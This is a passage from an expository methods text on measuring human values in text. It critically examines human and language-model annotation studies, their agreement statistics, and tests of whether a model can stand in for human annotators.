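Researchers can also look for values in existing preference data, as Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) did with Anthropic's dataset in *Value Imprint*. They drew seven broad categories from the literature on ethics and human values, and five researchers used these to label 6,501 conversations. They labelled 37% of the conversations as information seeking, 31% as wisdom or knowledge, and only 3% as justice and rights.

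The five first held several rounds of discussion and practice coding, using a shared codebook, to learn how the categories differed. Then, before the main work, they independently labelled the same 200 conversations and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, which is above Krippendorff's stricter threshold of 0.8 and far above most results for value labels. The result shows that these five could apply the labels consistently after working out together what the list meant. Obi and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that several people can do so once they understand the list.

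The preparation probably also settled cases that the written definitions leave open. The team labelled a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, but a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as wisdom or knowledge. Information seeking is supposed to be more urgent and practical. An outsider with only the codebook might well have put both in the same category.

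The team reports no alpha from before the discussions, so we can't tell how much the discussions raised it. Joint preparation can't fully explain the agreement, since the ValuesML annotators also trained together and agreed much less. Obi and colleagues had an easier task in some respects, with seven categories and one label per conversation. Many of their categories also follow the topic closely. Annotators can easily tell a user who wants to rob a dentist from one who asks about losing weight, whatever their views about values.

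The overall figure is a poor guide to the rare categories. If the 200 conversations resembled the rest, only about six concerned justice and rights.

Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels and applied it to the responses that Anthropic's workers had chosen and rejected.

| Category | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom or knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
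| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The two columns are almost identical, so these labels don't show which values the workers preferred. One reason is that the chosen and rejected versions share the same conversation up to the last response. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, of each text. If it kept the beginning, as such software normally does, it would often have missed the only part that differed. The results are better evidence of what people talked about with the model than of what they wanted from it. To find the values behind the choices, annotators would have to compare the two final responses and label what one offers that the other doesn't.

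## Language models as annotators of values

Obi and colleagues trained a classifier to extend five people's labels to a whole dataset. Many researchers now skip most of the human work and use a general language model to produce the labels. This is cheap enough to do for millions of texts, but someone still has to check whether the labels are good.

### A prompt in place of a guide

When a language model labels texts, the prompt serves as its annotation guidelines. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, told three models that they were experts in moral psychology and asked them to mark each of five moral foundations true or false for a text. The prompt gave only the foundations' names, such as "care/harm", although a prompt can include all the definitions, rules for borderline cases and examples that human annotators receive. The prompt in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*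 also just listed Schwartz's ten values, while the people who labelled the same texts had a guide with definitions and examples. A model given only names has to rely on what it learned about the theory in training.

Researchers usually compare a language model's labels with the majority label of several human annotators. They report F1 and its two components, precision (high when there are few false alarms) and recall (high when few values are missed). When annotators disagree, an F1 of 0.65 is hard to interpret, because a single annotator wouldn't match the majority perfectly either.

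Comparing the model with a single person is useful, but it is a weak test. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model rated 4,503 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. Its ratings typically differed from the average human rating by 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for one person's ratings. The paper interprets this to mean that the model was at least as good as the average annotator. But if four people rated each post and differed only through random noise, a model that knew the rating they would share without that noise would differ from their average by about 0.75 points, roughly half the tested model's error.

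The result also depends on whose labels the models are compared with. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students and one experienced linguist classify evaluative language in TED talks. The students agreed poorly with each other, and the models matched the experienced linguist best. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how well a second experienced linguist would have matched the first.

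### Values in Russian social media posts

Milkova and Rudnev wanted to know which of Schwartz's ten values people express on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. They collected about 7.5 million public posts and first had to separate posts that express a value from those that don't. Three experts, three crowdworkers and three runs of ChatGPT labelled a test sample.

| | Fleiss' kappa within the group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
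|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.53 | | | |
| Crowdworkers | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ChatGPT runs | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last three columns compare majority labels with those of the experts. ChatGPT's runs agreed almost perfectly with one another, but they agreed with the experts no better than the crowdworkers did. The kappa of 0.95 between runs measures intra-annotator agreement, which is how consistently one annotator repeats its own answers. It can't be compared with the 0.53 between three experts who read the posts independently. ChatGPT kept mistaking advertisements and stock inspirational phrases for values, and more runs would have repeated the same errors.

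For the individual values, ChatGPT-4 then labelled 20,000 posts five times each. Milkova and Rudnev used a low temperature (a setting that limits randomness) and shuffled which posts it received together, so that its answers would vary mainly when a post was ambiguous. They turned the five answers into a soft label of 1 if ChatGPT-4 found the value in at least four runs, 0.6 if it did in three, and 0 otherwise. They also tried simple averages, but models trained on those gave predictions that clustered together and separated clear cases from weak ones less well.

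These soft labels differ from the proportions of annotators described earlier, because a label of 0.6 means that one model's answers varied between runs, not that people disagreed. ChatGPT's answers did tend to be more consistent when all three experts saw a value. But even when it answered yes in all five runs, a majority of experts agreed only 58% of the time on average, and only 29% of the time for universalism.

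The experts' labels were themselves an uncertain benchmark. When the experts judged one value at a time, their kappa averaged 0.30 and fell to 0.09 for conformity. Three other experts, who could assign several values to each of 1,000 posts, reached 0.60 overall. The simple average of their kappas for the ten values is 0.49, which is a fairer comparison with 0.30 and still much higher. ChatGPT's F1 against these three experts' majority labels was 0.53. It rose to 0.64 when the researchers merged the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups, so some of the disagreement was between neighbouring values.

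Milkova and Rudnev treat the remaining disagreements between ChatGPT and the experts partly as reasonable differences in interpretation. This is fair for conformity, because the experts hardly agreed with each other on it. It is less convincing for errors that lean in one direction. ChatGPT often labelled posts as openness to change when the experts had not, including about 10% of the posts they assigned to conservation. For example, one writer "really, really, really" wanted to be healthy. The experts linked such posts to security, while ChatGPT apparently linked them to self-improvement.

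This lean may have affected the study's main results. Milkova and Rudnev used ChatGPT's labels to train a smaller model, which they applied to 1.1 million posts. In the smaller model's labels, stimulation was among the most common values and security among the less common, the reverse of what surveys in Russia show. The researchers suggest that people may not write most often about what matters most to them. That could be true, but a model that overestimates openness to change would produce the same pattern, and this one assigned openness to change to 16% of the posts that experts had assigned to conservation. The smaller model's headline F1 of 0.71 doesn't show which explanation is right, because it measures agreement with ChatGPT. Its F1 against the experts' labels was 0.53.

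### One thousand texts, four percentages

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* had models label texts first and people check the labels. ValueLlama, a model built to measure values, labelled about 70,000 Russian texts, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again. The two models chose the same main value for 14,516. For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers kept 100 of the highest-scoring texts. Each text then went to two of twelve people, who chose its main value without seeing the models' labels.

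The published percentages imply the following breakdown.

| What the two people chose | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the models' label | 611 |
| One chose the models' label | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| They chose two different other values | 37 |

At least one of the two people supported the models' label for 95.0% of texts, and both did for 61.1%. A single person matched it 78.1% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4% of texts, with a kappa of 0.582.

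The best single summary is the 78.1% rate at which individual annotators matched the labels, because it doesn't depend on the number of annotators. A reader who sees only the 95.0% for at least one annotator will think almost all the labels are right, and one who sees only the 61.1% for both will think two in five are doubtful, but both figures follow almost entirely from the 78.1%. If two people each match a label 78.1% of the time, independently, at least one will match it for 95.2% of texts and both will for 61.0%. With three people per text, at least one would match the same labels in 98.9% of cases and all three would in 47.6%. Adding annotators therefore raises the "at least one" figure even if the labels are no better.

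People matched the models (78.1%) more often than they matched each other (62.4%), but the researchers had kept only texts on which two models agreed, and preferred those with high scores. If they had started with texts on which two people agreed, the comparison would probably have favoured people, so the result doesn't show that the models are better judges. The figures also can't show how well the models label ordinary texts, because the researchers left out the texts on which the two models disagreed, which were two thirds of those both had labelled.

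The researchers then had other models label the 1,000 texts. The 20 models with reliable output scored 68.3% on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, scored 85.9%, higher than the typical person. But a label counted as correct if it matched the one two other models had chosen. On the 611 texts where both people had confirmed that label, the average was only 70.6%. The models often mislabelled universalism as benevolence (29.5% of cases, against 2.9% for the reverse), for example by reading a demand for equal treatment as kindness. Across all the texts, they overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0, the same pattern that Milkova and Rudnev found. Definitions in the prompt might have reduced these errors, but the researchers didn't try any.

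### Do models find more moral content than people?

Skorski and Landowska compared models with far more people. They combined over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that nearly 700 annotators had labelled for moral foundations. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025 or earlier.

They didn't use majority labels as the truth. They estimated it with a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model, a relative of MACE. MACE gives each annotator a single reliability score, whereas this model gives each one a table of error rates. The probability that text $i$ truly belongs in category $k$ is

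$$P(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the category is and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is how likely annotator $j$ is to give the label they actually gave if the truth is $k$. Each language model joined the calculation as one more annotator.

| | Missed a foundation that was present | Marked a foundation that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 10.1% |
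| Models | 19.4% | 16.1% |

The models usually ranked in the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on texts with and without a given moral foundation. But two of the three ranked in the bottom half for fairness on Reddit, where there were only six human annotators for comparison.

The claim that people miss half of the moral content needs caution, because the models' own labels helped determine which content counted as moral. The news data has about 73,000 annotations for 55,000 passages, or 1.3 per passage, so the estimate for many passages depends on one person's label and the model's. Suppose 30% of passages express care, and a person marks care as absent from a passage while Claude marks it as present. With the published error rates for care in the news data, the formula gives a 64% probability that care is present. The person's label then counts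 mostly as a miss because of the label from Claude, the model being tested.

Differences in instructions may also explain some of the gap. The guidelines for the Twitter data warned annotators against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", but the models' prompt contained no such warning. One expert reviewed posts where models had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the models in most cases. But some of the published examples are doubtful. In one, a commenter scolds someone for not calling the police about a stolen cat. Claude marked authority because the comment appeals to the police. No human annotator had found any moral content in the comment, and telling someone to report a theft doesn't obviously express respect for authority.

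### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes or no answer. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one person, $j$, and checks for each item whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the person does, with ties counting for both. The model beats the person if

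$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. The researcher repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, and this choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 texts the model does better on 20, the person does better on 25, and they tie on 55. The model then does at least as well as the person on a share of 0.75, and the person does at least as well as the model on 0.80. Before the correction for multiple tests, the model beats the person with an allowance of 0.2 ($t = -2.2$) but not with 0.1 ($t = -0.7$). The suggested values make the rule most lenient when the model would replace an expert. That makes sense for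 saving money, but less so for a project that hired experts to keep its labels true to a theory.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed Calderon and colleagues' test with at least one type of prompt. None of the tasks was to identify values, and results varied even within a task. When models rated support for queer teenagers, they did well on sensitivity but failed on several aspects that require more emotional understanding. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. A model that faithfully represented a minority would fail, though they suggest changes to the test for such cases.

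Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version for datasets where different people label different items, and tried it on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. The software draws three human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before ($R_h$) and after ($R_m$). It repeats this on resampled items. The model passes if

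$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the samples, so disagreement may grow by no more than a tenth. With the alpha of 0.49 that Kiesel and colleagues reported for arguments, the mixed group's alpha could fall to about 0.44.

Across 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. The task mattered more than the model. Swapping in Gemini raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45 for judgements about who was in the wrong in real-life anecdotes, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.06 for judgements of persuasiveness. None of the datasets involved labelling Schwartz's values, so a project collecting value labels would have to run the test itself.

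Passing the test is weak evidence of a model's quality when the human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. The five students who labelled the Dutch energy comments agreed so little that almost any model might have passed.

A model can also pass the test overall and still fit one group poorly. Four models passed on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, but when Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A failure is a good reason to look more closely at that group, but it doesn't prove a mismatch, because a small sample can also cause a failure. The three failures also aren't independent, since all three models were compared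 with the same raters' labels.

### Applying a definition and knowing what people want

A model could plausibly replace human annotators when the task is to apply a stated definition. It doesn't get tired after 54 questions, and it can relabel everything when the rules change, which the ValuesML annotators couldn't do. The team still has to check a sample of the model's labels against the definition. The checkers should label the sample themselves before they see the model's labels, because annotators tend to adopt suggested labels.

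The sample also helps to correct counts, which can be badly wrong for rare values. Suppose humility appears in 5% of one party's sentences and 10% of another's, and a model has the average error rates from Skorski and Landowska's study. It will report 19.3% and 22.5%. Both figures are far too high, and the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.2. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes the classic correction, which divides the gap by one minus the two error rates, here $1 - 0.194 - 0.161 = 0.645$. This restores the 5 points, but only if the model's error rates are the same for both parties. Checking this requires sentences from each party, hand-labelled by people with similar labelling habits. The ValuesML teams might not meet that condition, since they labelled 86% of the Hebrew sentences with a value but only 30% of the French and English ones, and part of that difference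 comes from the annotators.

A model can only predict what particular people consider good or better. Epstein and colleagues found low agreement between models and individuals even on which values a post expresses. Even if agreement were high, the model's labels would still be predictions rather than those people's own judgements. The replacement tests swap one label in three, but a team that then uses the model alone gets a single reading per text and loses any minority views. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version, which a model also fails if it makes the labels too uniform. A model that passed would still have learned from past answers. One trained on the 2020 survey in Súdwest-Fryslân might predict accurately how residents weighed the landscape against energy independence that spring, but if a wind farm has gone up since then, the council would have to ask them again.
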